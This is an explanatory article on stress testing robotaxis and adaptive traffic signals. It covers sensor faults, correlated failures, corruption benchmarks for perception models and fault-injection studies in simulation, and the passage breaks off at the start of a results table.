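# Stress testing of deployed control systems under degraded inputs and at city scale

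## What these systems are and how their inputs fail

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers with no human driver. An adaptive traffic signal changes the length or order of its green lights as traffic changes. Both are control systems. They measure their surroundings, compute an action, carry it out and measure again, without a person approving each step. Stress testing puts such a system under worse conditions than it normally meets, to find out where it stops working properly and what happens then. The stress may come from degraded inputs, meaning information that is missing, late, noisy, blocked or wrong. It may also come from scale, since a fault that strands one car in a small trial can strand hundreds in a city-wide service.

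Both kinds of system are in daily use. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in 11 US cities in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) gave the number of cities as 15 that same month. The counts may differ because only one includes cities where the public cannot yet ride. Cities have long used adaptive signal systems such as SCOOT and SCATS, according to Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues' *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025). Signals run by reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy by trial and error, are still largely confined to simulation.

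### From sensor to brake

Braking when traffic ahead slows is an ordinary decision for a robotaxi. Waymo (2021) described a case in which cameras and radar detect the slowing traffic from a long distance and the car begins to decelerate. Lidar adds detail as a truck in the queue comes closer. Cameras supply colour and texture, so they can be used to read signs and signal lights. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves and works in rain, fog and snow. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional cloud of points.

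Perception software turns these measurements into a list of objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time for quick reactions, and a slower vision-language model that handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. The car finds its own position by matching live sensor data against a detailed map that Waymo makes before service begins in an area, so it does not depend on GPS alone. Prediction software then computes several possible paths for each nearby road user, and planning software generates a trajectory, which is the car's path and speed over the next moments. A separate validation layer checks that trajectory before the command goes to the brakes.

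Errors pass down this chain. If perception misses a truck, the system predicts no path for it, and the planner treats its lane as empty. A check on the trajectory can catch a bad plan, but it cannot detect a missing object if it relies on the same object list. Waymo's independent collision-avoidance systems therefore matter, because they can slow or stop the car when the primary system fails to respond. Its cars also have second braking and steering systems and separate power supplies. According to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), all real-time driving decisions happen onboard within milliseconds, on two computing engines that run in parallel so that either can take over from the other.

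The car still gets much of what it uses from outside this loop. The map is stored, so it goes out of date when a road crew closes a lane. The mobile network carries messages to and from the car. The fleet's servers assign trips, distribute software and set the areas that cars may enter. Remote assistance staff answer a vehicle's queries or suggest what it should do.

Companies described how they organise this assistance in response to a February 2026 inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told him that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can advise a truck but cannot steer it, and that a truck which receives no answer should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gave similar accounts in their letters. Tesla also lets its operators drive a car directly as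 a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

The delays explain why Waymo does not rely on remote agents to brake. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from US centres and 250 from those abroad, and the company told Markey that a full exchange, including the agent's time to look and reply, takes seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres each second, so an agent can help with a route around a parked van but not with a child who runs into the road. Aurora, Waymo and Zoox all said that their vehicles can reach a safe stop without a connection, but they were describing intended behaviour and gave Markey no measured results.

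### From detector to green light

The loop at a junction is slower and simpler. The *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an archived handbook from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), describes its common form, actuated control. A detector registers a vehicle and places a call, which is a request for a phase (a timed green for one or more movements). The phase starts with a minimum green. Further vehicles then extend the green, and the phase ends, or "gaps out", when none arrives within a set passage time. If the traffic never breaks and vehicles are waiting elsewhere, the phase ends at its maximum green, or "maxes out".

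A detector covers only one spot, so the controller has to infer the queue. For an approach whose nearest detector lies upstream of the stop line, FHWA assumes one vehicle for every 25 feet between the two and allows 3 + 2*n* seconds of green to clear *n* vehicles. With the detector 100 feet back, *n* is 4 and the minimum green is 11 seconds. An adaptive system replaces this fixed assumption with a running estimate, which in its simplest form is a sum for each approach:

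queue now = queue before + arrivals counted − departures counted

The computer then selects the phase, or the split of green time, that should cut waiting most, often across several junctions. Counting errors accumulate in the queue estimate. If the upstream detector misses one car in ten, the estimate falls further below the real queue every cycle until something resets it.

The effect of a broken detector on traffic depends on how it breaks. If it is stuck on, the green can run to its maximum with nobody there, and FHWA gives broken detectors as one reason for having a maximum. If it is dead, no call arrives, and a fully actuated controller may skip the phase and leave drivers at a red light. Engineers can prevent this with a recall setting, which places the call automatically. Fixed-time control uses no detectors, so their failure doesn't affect it, but it cannot respond to an unexpected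 queue.

None of these errors should produce two conflicting greens. At most US junctions, the phases follow what FHWA describes as a ring-and-barrier structure, which lets northbound and southbound traffic run together but never eastbound with southbound. A separate piece of hardware, the conflict monitor, guards against controller malfunctions. According to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), it overrides the controller when it detects an unsafe condition and switches every signal head to flashing. The US rules in *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* require an independent flasher at each signal, and in Texas, under TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual*, a malfunction should produce flashing red on all sides. The monitor doesn't check the controller's traffic estimates, so it won't intervene if a false queue count leads the controller to give a long but lawful green to an empty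 road.

### How inputs degrade

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues faults in cameras, lidar and radar, and gives examples of most classes of degraded input. An input is missing when nothing arrives, as when ageing timing circuits make a lidar drop whole frames. An input is late when it describes an earlier moment. If a camera image lags the lidar by a tenth of a second, a car crossing at 50 km/h appears in two places 1.4 metres apart. Noise is spurious variation, such as the stray points that a worn lidar photodetector adds to the point cloud.

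An input is blocked when something physical obstructs the sensor, such as ice or road grime on a lens. Waymo (2026) fits its cameras with cleaning systems and relies on lidar and radar when a camera's view is limited. Wrong inputs are the hardest to catch from the signal alone, because they can be clear and arrive on time but still be false. Waymo gives the example of a stop sign that is actually a reflection in a shop window or part of an advertisement on the back of a bus. The camera is working perfectly, and only a comparison with lidar shows that there is no sign there.

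The classes describe the input that arrives but not its cause. A lidar that returns too few points may have a failing laser diode, or it may be in fog. Safety engineers treat a failing diode as an internal fault, covered by ISO 26262, the standard for hazards from malfunctioning electronics. They treat fog as an external condition, covered by ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when working equipment is inadequate for the situation. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both, as perception researchers commonly do, but the remedies differ. A spare lidar of the same model solves the diode problem but doesn't help in fog. Some cases combine the two, as when a slightly misaligned sensor is adequate on a clear day but inadequate in rain.

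### Faults that arrive together

Backups work best against faults that occur independently. Suppose a camera and a lidar are each useless for one hour in a thousand. If the causes are unrelated, both are out at the same time for one hour in a million. If fog causes both outages, that figure stays close to one in a thousand, and the second sensor adds almost no protection. Faults that tend to occur together are called correlated faults, and when a single cause disables several components, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

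Sensors on one vehicle may fail together because of weather, dirt, or a shared power supply or clock. Mixing sensor types helps, because fog degrades radar far less than it degrades cameras or lidar. But mud or ice can still coat a camera lens, a lidar window and a radar cover on the same drive.

The cars in a fleet share software and servers, so a software flaw in one car is in all of them, and having more cars gives no protection against it. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

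In a city, systems owned by different organisations are also linked. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars in San Francisco stopped at dark traffic lights when a substation fire in December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. The junctions had separate controllers and the cars' sensors were working, but they all depended on the same grid.

### Operating limits and the safe stop

Developers manage these risks first by limiting where and when a system runs. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they designed it for. Geographic limits are easy to enforce, but other conditions, such as weather, can change during a trip. A cloudburst can put a car outside its ODD, and the system then has to detect the change with the same sensors that the rain is degrading. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars got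 stuck on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026); it had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one of them drove into a flooded road in San Antonio.

When a car cannot continue its trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. How much risk may remain in that state is disputed. Under the automation levels defined by the engineering body SAE, a level 4 system handles its own fallback, while a level 3 system needs a person ready to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls for the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a vehicle that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. One objection to a strict minimum is that a car with failed steering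 should stop where it is, but this objection applies much less to a working car that is waiting for advice.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes a safety case as a formal explanation of how a company determines that its system is safe enough for public roads without a driver, together with the supporting evidence. That evidence covers the system, the development methods, the validation metrics and the test results. A safety case applies to a stated use. If it includes the claim that a car will stop safely after losing its connection, the evidence may come entirely from cars that stopped one at a time, which does not show what happens when many stop at once.

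That evidence does not apply when many cars stop at once. A single stopped car has lost most of its power to injure, other drivers can steer around it, and a recovery crew can reach it. Hundreds of stopped cars take up the space those drivers and crews need. After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, several robotaxis stalled in travel lanes, shuttle buses got stuck in the same congestion, and tow trucks took hours to get through it, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Smith has also watched robotaxis block one another. The order in which they move then matters, and software that treats each car separately cannot work it out.

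### What grows between a pilot and a city

A pilot is a deployment whose operator limits the number of vehicles or junctions, the area, or the operating conditions. A deployment becomes city-wide when one event can affect many units and the city's own services at once. Four quantities grow as a pilot expands to city-wide operation, though not necessarily together.

The most obvious effect of scale is that a larger fleet encounters rare faults more often. A fault that occurs once in a million miles would occur about once in two years in a pilot that covers 10,000 miles a week. Waymo's fleet drove more than four million miles a week in February 2026, and at that mileage the same fault would occur about four times a week.

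Driving more miles on familiar streets does not expose a self-driving car to the variety of conditions it would meet in new places, seasons and types of road. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a Waymo that tried to drive past a rolling roadblock on a California freeway, where a patrol car weaves across the lanes to hold traffic back. A service that stays off freeways could run for years without encountering a rolling roadblock.

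The number of units that one event can affect depends on what the units share. A software flaw affects every car running that release, in every city, whereas a storm or power cut affects only the cars in one place. Doubling the fleet within one city therefore increases the number of cars that a local event can affect, but doubling it by opening in a second city does not. The number of traffic signals exposed to one event also increases when a system grows from a trial on one corridor to a central computer that times several hundred junctions.

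Load on shared support is the least visible of the four. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That is enough when requests are rare and scattered. But if 700 cars in one city sent requests at the same moment, and each took an agent thirty seconds, every agent would have ten to answer. The last car would wait about five minutes, perhaps in a live lane, then meet the next dark signal and send another request. This estimate is optimistic because Waymo certifies agents for particular kinds of request, so not all 70 could take every one.

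Waymo told Markey that its cars now send fewer requests per mile, which lowers the average load but does not limit the peak. Zoox told him that it reduces the number of available robotaxis when its centres are busy, but this does little for cars already stopped in the street. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Markey said that none of the seven companies that replied had disclosed how often its assistants intervene. Without that figure, a city cannot estimate how much spare capacity remote support has on an ordinary day, let alone during a blackout.

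## Tests of perception models on corrupted sensor data

Perception software can fail before a vehicle sends any command to its brakes, and researchers can test this software without a car. They take recordings in which people have marked every vehicle and pedestrian, alter them in a defined way, and score how well the software still finds the marked objects. Each alteration, such as adding fog or dropping lidar points at a set severity, is called a corruption. The test is open-loop, meaning that the recording plays on regardless of the software's output, so nothing brakes or swerves. But researchers can compare results on exactly the same street scene with and without fog, which is impossible in a road trial.

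### Scoring a corrupted test

The usual method comes from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set called ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to a standard collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions include sensor noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five severities. Developers are supposed to train only on ordinary photographs, because a model trained on the fog used in the test may still fail in other kinds of fog.

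Driving researchers adapted the scores as well as the method. Many of them use nuScenes, a dataset of drives recorded with six cameras and a lidar. Its main measure, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), runs from 0 to 1. Half of the score is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects present and reports fewer that aren't there. The other half depends on errors in the position, size, heading, speed and attributes of the objects it finds.

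Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, use two robustness scores based on NDS. The first is corruption error (CE), which compares a model's shortfall from a perfect score with that of a baseline model. For one corruption, summed over its severities:

CE = Σ(1 − NDS of the model) ÷ Σ(1 − NDS of the baseline)

The average over all corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), and a value below 100% means that the model beats the baseline. The second score, the resilience rate (RR), compares a model with itself:

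RR = average NDS under the corruption ÷ NDS on clean data

The mean resilience rate (mRR) is the resilience rate averaged over all corruptions. Other benchmarks use the same ratio under other names, such as "resistance ability", or subtract it from one to get a relative loss.

Two camera-only detectors in the paper's results show that the scores can rank models differently. The baseline, DETR3D, has a clean NDS of 0.422 and keeps 45.3% of it in simulated snow, which leaves 0.191. BEVFormer starts at 0.517 but keeps only 35.9%, which leaves 0.186, so it loses its clean-data lead of almost ten points. BEVFormer's corruption error in snow is therefore (1 − 0.186) ÷ (1 − 0.191), or about 101%. Over all eight corruptions, BEVFormer is slightly better than the baseline on mCE (98% against 100%) but clearly worse on mRR (60% against 71%).

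Neither the absolute score nor the resilience rate is enough alone. One detector in the same comparison kept 77% of its clean score, the highest share of any detector, but its clean score was only 0.262, so its score on corrupted data was about 0.20. An operator deciding whether cars may drive in snow needs the absolute score in snow. The resilience rate shows how far a good result in clear weather overstates performance in bad weather. Hendrycks and Dietterich had found a similar difference between absolute and relative measures in image classifiers. Mean corruption error fell by about a quarter between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, but robustness relative to clean accuracy hardly changed.

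### Benchmarks for cameras, lidar and both

Within months, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the same 15 corruptions to object detection datasets, including the Cityscapes driving images. But lidar has faults that don't occur in photographs, and a car's motion adds more. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar, including crosstalk between nearby lidars, small errors in the car's estimate of its own motion, and misalignment between sensors. They applied these to three driving datasets to make KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, and tested 24 detectors. Motion-related corruptions reduced accuracy the most, and camera-only detectors became much less accurate when the images were corrupted.

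*RoboBEV* (2023) focused on cameras and applied eight corruptions at three severities. In the 2024 version, Xie and colleagues tested 33 models, three of which also used lidar. At the hardest level of RoboBEV's "camera crash" corruption, five of the six cameras provide no data. *Robo3D* (2023) covers only lidar. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied ten corruptions to detectors that fuse camera and lidar data.

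The scores in these papers are out of date, but researchers still use the tests. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) evaluates its detector on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. *RESBev* (2026) follows RoboBEV's procedure for camera models and adds deliberate attacks on the images. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a score on nuScenes-C 7.2 mAP points higher than that of BEVFusion, a widely used camera-lidar detector. Developers ran these tests on their own designs, so the results are better evidence of progress over an older model than of how well the best current detector works in fog.

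Published scores from different papers cannot be reliably ranked against each other. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) treats other papers' scores only as context, because the corruption recipes, severity levels, model versions and scoring software differ. It bases its own claims on baselines that its team re-ran under the same conditions. Readers can also confuse two datasets that are both called nuScenes-C. The version by Dong and colleagues corrupts cameras and lidar at five severities, while the RoboBEV team's version corrupts only cameras, at three severities.

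### Fusion when one sensor fails

Xie and colleagues found that BEVFusion, which detects objects using cameras and lidar, coped much better with losing its cameras than with losing most of its lidar coverage. With both sensors working, it scored an NDS of 0.714 and an mAP of 0.685. Setting every camera pixel to zero lowered the NDS only to 0.680. To simulate lidar failure, they kept only the points within 45 degrees either side of straight ahead, because no detector they tried could work without any lidar points. BEVFusion's NDS then fell to 0.334 and its mAP to 0.079.

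mAP shows the damage better than NDS does, because about 0.29 of the remaining NDS of 0.334 comes from the half of the score that grades only the objects the detector found. A version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone reached an mAP of 0.356, more than four times that of the fused version without most of its lidar. The camera images therefore contained plenty of usable information, but the fused detector had learned to depend on lidar and could make little use of them. Losing the camera did far less harm, though with darkened images and perfect lidar the fused detector still scored 0.679, slightly below the 0.693 of a version that had never used cameras.

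A second sensor works as a backup only if the software can work without the first, which depends on the software's design and training. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared five fusion detectors, and the most robust, CMT, was trained on examples in which one sensor was missing at random. SparseFusion, which came second, runs detection separately for each sensor and exchanges only a little information before the final result, so noise in one branch is less likely to spread. TransFusion makes its initial estimates of object positions from lidar alone, and it was exceptionally sensitive to lidar faults.

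Recent designs take similar approaches. MambaFusion randomly withholds a sensor during training with a probability of 0.15. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a fusion module that can handle one missing or corrupted sensor. *Repair Before You Fuse* leaves the trained detector unchanged and corrects the damaged sensor's features (the patterns the network extracts from the sensor's data) before they reach the fusion stage. This can help only while the sensor still produces data.

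### Fusion when several sensors degrade

Good results with one failed sensor do not carry over to fog, which degrades cameras and lidar together. Xie and colleagues left fog and snow out of their fusion tests for exactly this reason. The eight-corruption suite in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) has the same gap, since it corrupts all six camera images while the lidar stays clean, or the reverse. The main benchmarks differ on this point:

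| Benchmark | Data altered | Camera and lidar degraded together? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Single photographs | No |
| KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, by Dong and colleagues | Camera and lidar | Yes, in weather, fast-moving objects and changes of object shape |
| RoboBEV | Camera, plus loss of one whole sensor for fusion models | No |
| Robo3D | Lidar | No |
| MultiCorrupt | Camera and lidar | Yes, in fog, snow, motion blur and misalignment |

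Fusion helps less in tests where both sensors degrade together. MambaFusion scored 1.7 points higher than RoboFusion, an earlier detector built for robustness, in rain and 0.8 higher in strong sunlight, but 0.5 lower in fog and 1.9 lower in snow. The paper attributes the snow result to both sensors degrading at once. It also reports larger gains under camera noise than under lidar noise, which fits the finding that lidar can replace a camera more easily than the reverse.

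*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The network was trained on clean data, but it maintained its accuracy when both sensors were corrupted with heavy fog, snow and motion blur by adapting how it combined the two inputs. Dong and colleagues also found fusion models more resistant overall than models with a single type of sensor. Fusion is still useful in bad weather, but these results don't justify assuming that the camera and lidar fail independently when estimating how often both will fail.

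The joint tests still have two gaps. None of these benchmarks corrupts radar, the sensor that fog affects least, so their scores may understate how well a car with radar would perform. The benchmarks also mostly apply one cause of corruption at a time, but a car may drive into fog with mud already on its lidar window. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that real conditions can combine in ways their list does not cover. They did test simultaneous camera and lidar noise, which Possenti and colleagues count among the few attempts at compound faults.

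### A toolkit for camera, lidar and radar faults

The fault catalogue by Possenti and colleagues comes with open-source software that covers all three sensors. Its 94 routines fall into five categories:

| Category | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 15 | 8 | 3 | Cracked lens, weak laser diode, failed antenna elements |
| Environmental | 13 | 10 | 11 | Glare, fog, false radar echoes from reflective surroundings |
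| Calibration | 4 | 2 | 3 | Lens distortion, shifted mounting, radar beam off its axis |
| Software | 6 | 4 | 6 | Half an image missing, valid lidar points discarded, outdated radar targets |
| Combined | 3 | 3 | 3 | Cracked lens with condensation, faulty lidar scanner in fog |

The routines alter recorded images, lidar point clouds and radar scans, and most have four severity levels, from mild to extreme. The team based the levels on a physical relation where one was available and set most of the others by its own judgement. For lidar in fog, the software multiplies the strength of a return from distance *r* by exp(−2σ*r*), where σ measures how strongly the fog weakens light. It then deletes every return from beyond the visibility distance, 3.912 ÷ σ. If visibility is 50 metres, σ is about 0.078 per metre, and a return from an object 25 metres away keeps about 2% of its strength.

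A fault's timing matters as well as its strength, so the toolkit applies faults in bursts of consecutive frames. Within a burst, a lens crack keeps the same shape, noise changes from frame to frame, and an ageing laser can weaken step by step. A late lidar or camera frame can be up to 0.8 seconds old. To simulate a crash in a camera's driver software, the toolkit repeats the last good image. This is harder to notice than the equivalent lidar fault, which delivers an empty point cloud. The toolkit labels every altered frame with the fault and its severity, so developers can measure how quickly a monitoring system detects a fault and whether it identifies the fault correctly.

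Such monitoring is necessary because fusion can't correct every fault by giving one sensor less weight. If a bump shifts the lidar's mounting, the camera and lidar can each appear to work normally but place the same cyclist in different positions, and changing their weights does not realign them.

Possenti and colleagues have done little to validate the toolkit so far. They illustrated it on one frame per sensor, and for several of the lidar and radar images they chose the random pattern with the largest effect out of 100. They did not calibrate the severities against worn or dirty sensors. They also ran no detector on the altered data, so the toolkit has not yet produced evidence about how any perception system performs on degraded data. The toolkit handles each sensor's stream separately, applies at most one fault per frame, and combines faults only within a single sensor, so users who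 want matching fog across camera, lidar and radar have to coordinate it themselves. It is still a promising way to run tests that earlier benchmarks left out.

### Synthetic weather and real weather

Several research groups have recorded sensor data while driving through bad weather instead of simulating it. Dong and colleagues list three of the resulting datasets: Seeing Through Fog, Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions and Ithaca365. Real recordings capture the weather's actual effects on the sensors, including some that a simulation may omit, such as road spray.

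Datasets recorded in real bad weather make it hard to isolate the cause of a failure. Dong and colleagues point out that these datasets are small and expensive to collect, and that they come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the data on which most detectors train. If a detector does badly on a snowy Canadian road, the cause may be the snow, an unfamiliar lidar or an unfamiliar street layout. Adding synthetic snow to a familiar recording avoids this ambiguity, but the snow may not be realistic.

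The evidence that synthetic weather is realistic is encouraging but limited. Dong and colleagues report that detectors performed consistently on their synthetic weather and on real bad-weather data. This supports using synthetic weather to compare detectors. It gives weaker support for trusting the size of a performance drop, which depends on how severe the designers made the weather. In RoboBEV, DETR3D kept 93% of its clean score in fog and 45% in snow. Fog may be much easier for it, or the simulated fog may have been thin. The benchmark's fog settings are the thickness and smoothness of an image effect, so nobody can match them to a weather record. Its designers also avoided severities that would entirely destroy performance, which excludes some of the conditions an operator most needs to know about.

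MultiCorrupt is easier to interpret because it specifies fog by visibility, at roughly 300, 150 or 50 metres, and snowfall in millimetres per hour. It also bases the fog in the images on the lidar fog settings, so conditions are similar for both sensors. Dong and colleagues used physical models of rain, snow and fog for lidar but visual effects for the camera, so the two may not represent the same weather. A mismatch could make fusion appear to perform better or worse than it would on a real foggy road.

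An image's appearance is also an unreliable guide to how much a corruption will reduce a model's accuracy. Xie and colleagues compared the pixel values of clean and corrupted images and found that motion blur barely changed their distribution, even though it markedly reduced detection accuracy.

A stronger comparison would use recordings from the same car in clear weather and in real snow, then add synthetic snow to the clear recording. Possenti and colleagues propose doing this with the real rain and snow sequences in Boreas, the multi-season dataset on which they demonstrated their toolkit. Another option is to test real sensors in a weather chamber, using artificial fog of known density.

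### Why lost accuracy is not a crash risk

Suppose fog cuts a detector's mAP by 30%. It doesn't follow that the car is 30% more likely to crash, or even that its risk rises by any particular amount. For one kind of degraded input, the calculation would need at least three quantities:

crashes per mile = times the car meets the condition per mile × chance that perception then fails in a way that matters × chance that the failure leads to a crash

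How often a deployed system encounters each kind of corruption depends on the city's weather and on the limits the operator sets. A benchmark doesn't measure this, and it gives only a rough indication of how well the system will perform when corruption occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs, but their published score gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. The driving benchmarks also weight their corruptions equally, so a rare fault counts as much as a daily one.

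Detection scores also average over objects that differ greatly in their importance for driving, such as a parked van on the far side of the junction and a child in the lane ahead. False detections matter too, since a phantom obstacle can make a car brake hard in front of following traffic.

The pattern of misses over time can matter even more than their number. Two detectors running at ten frames a second might each have a 90% detection rate for pedestrians. If the first misses at random, the chance that it misses a given pedestrian for a whole second is one in ten billion. The second might miss the same one pedestrian in ten in every frame, so a vehicle relying on it could hit that person. Degraded inputs tend to produce the second pattern, because mud on a lens or a dead lidar sector hides the same part of the scene in frame after frame.

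Whether a missed object causes a crash depends on the rest of the system. Radar may detect it, an independent collision-avoidance system may stop the car, or the car may already have slowed because of the fog. Only a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what it sees next, can include such effects. The benchmarks also tested research detectors with published code and weights, not the perception software of a working robotaxi fleet. Real-world crashes, such as those of Teslas in poor visibility, provide evidence about outcomes, which accuracy scores do not measure.

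A benchmark can still expose a weakness cheaply and early, as the lidar-loss test did for BEVFusion. For such a result to be useful to a city, a robotaxi company would have to test its own software under the same corruptions and report how long the software failed to detect people and vehicles in the car's path, how far away they were, and whether the system detected that its inputs had degraded.

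## Fault injection and automated failure search in simulation

Closed-loop simulation can show what a car does after its inputs fail. The simulator generates the street, the other road users and the sensor data, and the driving software steers and brakes the simulated car. If the software stops detecting a truck for half a second, the car may hit it, or may brake late and recover. In fault injection, testers introduce a fault into such a run to observe what follows. They can repeat the same failure as often as they like without endangering anyone.

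### The steps of an experiment

Testers first run the scenario several times without a fault, in what are called golden runs, because a closed loop of several programs never behaves exactly the same way twice. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, made 50 golden runs of each scenario with their tool, DriveFI. In a city scenario that used Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the median closest distance to an obstacle ahead was 11.2 metres.

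The next step is to write a fault plan, which specifies what to corrupt, when, and with what false value. The target may be a sensor, a variable that one software module passes to another, a register in the processor, or the final command to the brakes. The fault may last one camera frame or many. For example, a plan might set the throttle to its maximum for 30 frames, starting at frame 400.

Testers then run the loop with the fault and compare the result with the golden runs. *Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) describes the possible outcomes. A fault is masked if every monitored value stays within its golden range. Otherwise it may crash or hang the software, which other parts of the system can detect, or it may silently change a value. A silent change may reach the steering, brake or throttle command, and a wrong command may or may not endanger the car.

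DriveFI measures that danger with a quantity called the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop under the hardest comfortable braking. The car is safe while δ is positive. In one example, a car is travelling on a freeway at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 km/h) with a δ of 20 metres. Another driver changes lanes in front of it, which cuts δ to 2 metres. DriveFI then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, δ falls below zero and the car crashes. The same false command a few seconds earlier would have left the car far more room to recover.

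### Early tools and random faults

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested a neural network that drove from a single forward camera in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The AVFI tool can corrupt sensor data, flip bits in hardware, delay or reorder messages, and add noise to the network's parameters. It records the share of trips completed, the traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time between a fault and the first violation. In preliminary results, violations rose markedly when the network's commands reached the car late. One delay was 30 frames, or two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. The tests showed that the method worked, but they gave little indication of how well a commercial robotaxi would handle such faults, because the single-camera network had none of a robotaxi's backups.

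Kayotee came closer to a commercial system because it injected faults into Nvidia's driving software. It could flip bits in the processors, corrupt variables in the software, or falsify the commands sent to the car. However, Jha and colleagues published no numerical results, because the software was proprietary.

DriveFI measured the effects of injected faults on Nvidia's DriveAV software as well as Apollo. In 2,400 runs of DriveAV, the team flipped one or two bits in the result of a randomly chosen graphics-processor instruction, as a stray particle of radiation might. About 1.9% of these faults silently changed a driving command, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang, but no run became unsafe. Jha and colleagues give several reasons for this resilience: the software recalculates its plan many times a second, so fresh data soon replace a corrupted value; filters smooth out sudden jumps;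 and most moments of a drive have enough safety margin to tolerate a brief mistake.

Longer faults were more dangerous, though the software could sometimes recover. When DriveFI corrupted DriveAV's throttle for 30 consecutive frames, DriveAV later braked enough to cancel the extra speed. A fault of the same length in Apollo ended in an unsafe state because it began too late in the scenario for the car to stop. Removing obstacles or lane markings from the software's model of the road did less harm to DriveAV than to Apollo, partly because DriveAV has a separate network that detects open road. That network can keep the car out of an occupied space even when the object detector misidentifies what is there.

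### A targeted search for dangerous faults

Random injection wastes most of its runs on moments when a fault does no harm, but trying every fault at every moment takes too long. DriveFI could inject 41 types of single fault into Apollo at any of a scenario's 2,400 frames, which gives 98,400 candidates. Running all of them for one scenario, at nine minutes each, would take 615 days.

DriveFI therefore uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables in the driving software affect one another and the car's motion. For each candidate fault, it sets one variable to the false value, estimates the car's most likely motion in the next step, and recalculates δ. It keeps only the faults that reduce δ from a positive value to zero or less. This search selected 561 faults across three scenarios in under four hours. Full simulation of those faults took another 54 hours, and 460 of them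 (82%) caused a collision or a lane violation.

The 561 dangerous faults clustered in 68 of the 7,200 frames. Typically, these were frames in which the software first registered a pedestrian, the car began to brake, or the car was turning with no vehicle ahead to follow. One scenario had no dangerous faults because every other vehicle was in another lane. A random draw from the full list of faults would have picked a dangerous one about once in 530 tries.

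Jha and colleagues describe the search as 3,690 times faster than exhaustive testing. That figure compares 615 days of exhaustive testing for a single scenario with the four hours the search took to select faults. The speedup is closer to 760 times when all three scenarios and the simulation time are included, which is still enough to make the test practical. The search's 82% hit rate doesn't mean that four in five faults cause accidents on the road. The experiment also doesn't show how many dangerous faults the search missed, because nobody ran the exhaustive test.

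### False perceptions, whatever their cause

A planner that receives no report of a cyclist behaves the same way whether the cause is mud, a software bug or a failing laser. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) therefore test the effect of a perception failure without modelling its cause. They alter the list of vehicles after perception has produced it and before the control software uses it. They call any false list a hallucination, including one that omits a real vehicle.

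The simulated car must cross a one-way street at a junction without signals. Five vehicles with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h, and the car has to time its arrival to fit a gap. The team tested 200 combinations of hallucination type, setting, probability and persistence, with about 50 runs of each. In all, they completed 18,356 valid runs, 9,661 with hallucinations injected and 8,695 without. Both groups included ordinary sensor error.

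Without injection, the odds of a collision were roughly one in a hundred. Injection multiplied them by 3.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.51 to 3.85. The average closest distance to another vehicle also fell, from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. The types of hallucination differed widely:

| Hallucination | Odds of collision, relative to runs without injection | Reduction in average closest distance |
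|---|---|---|
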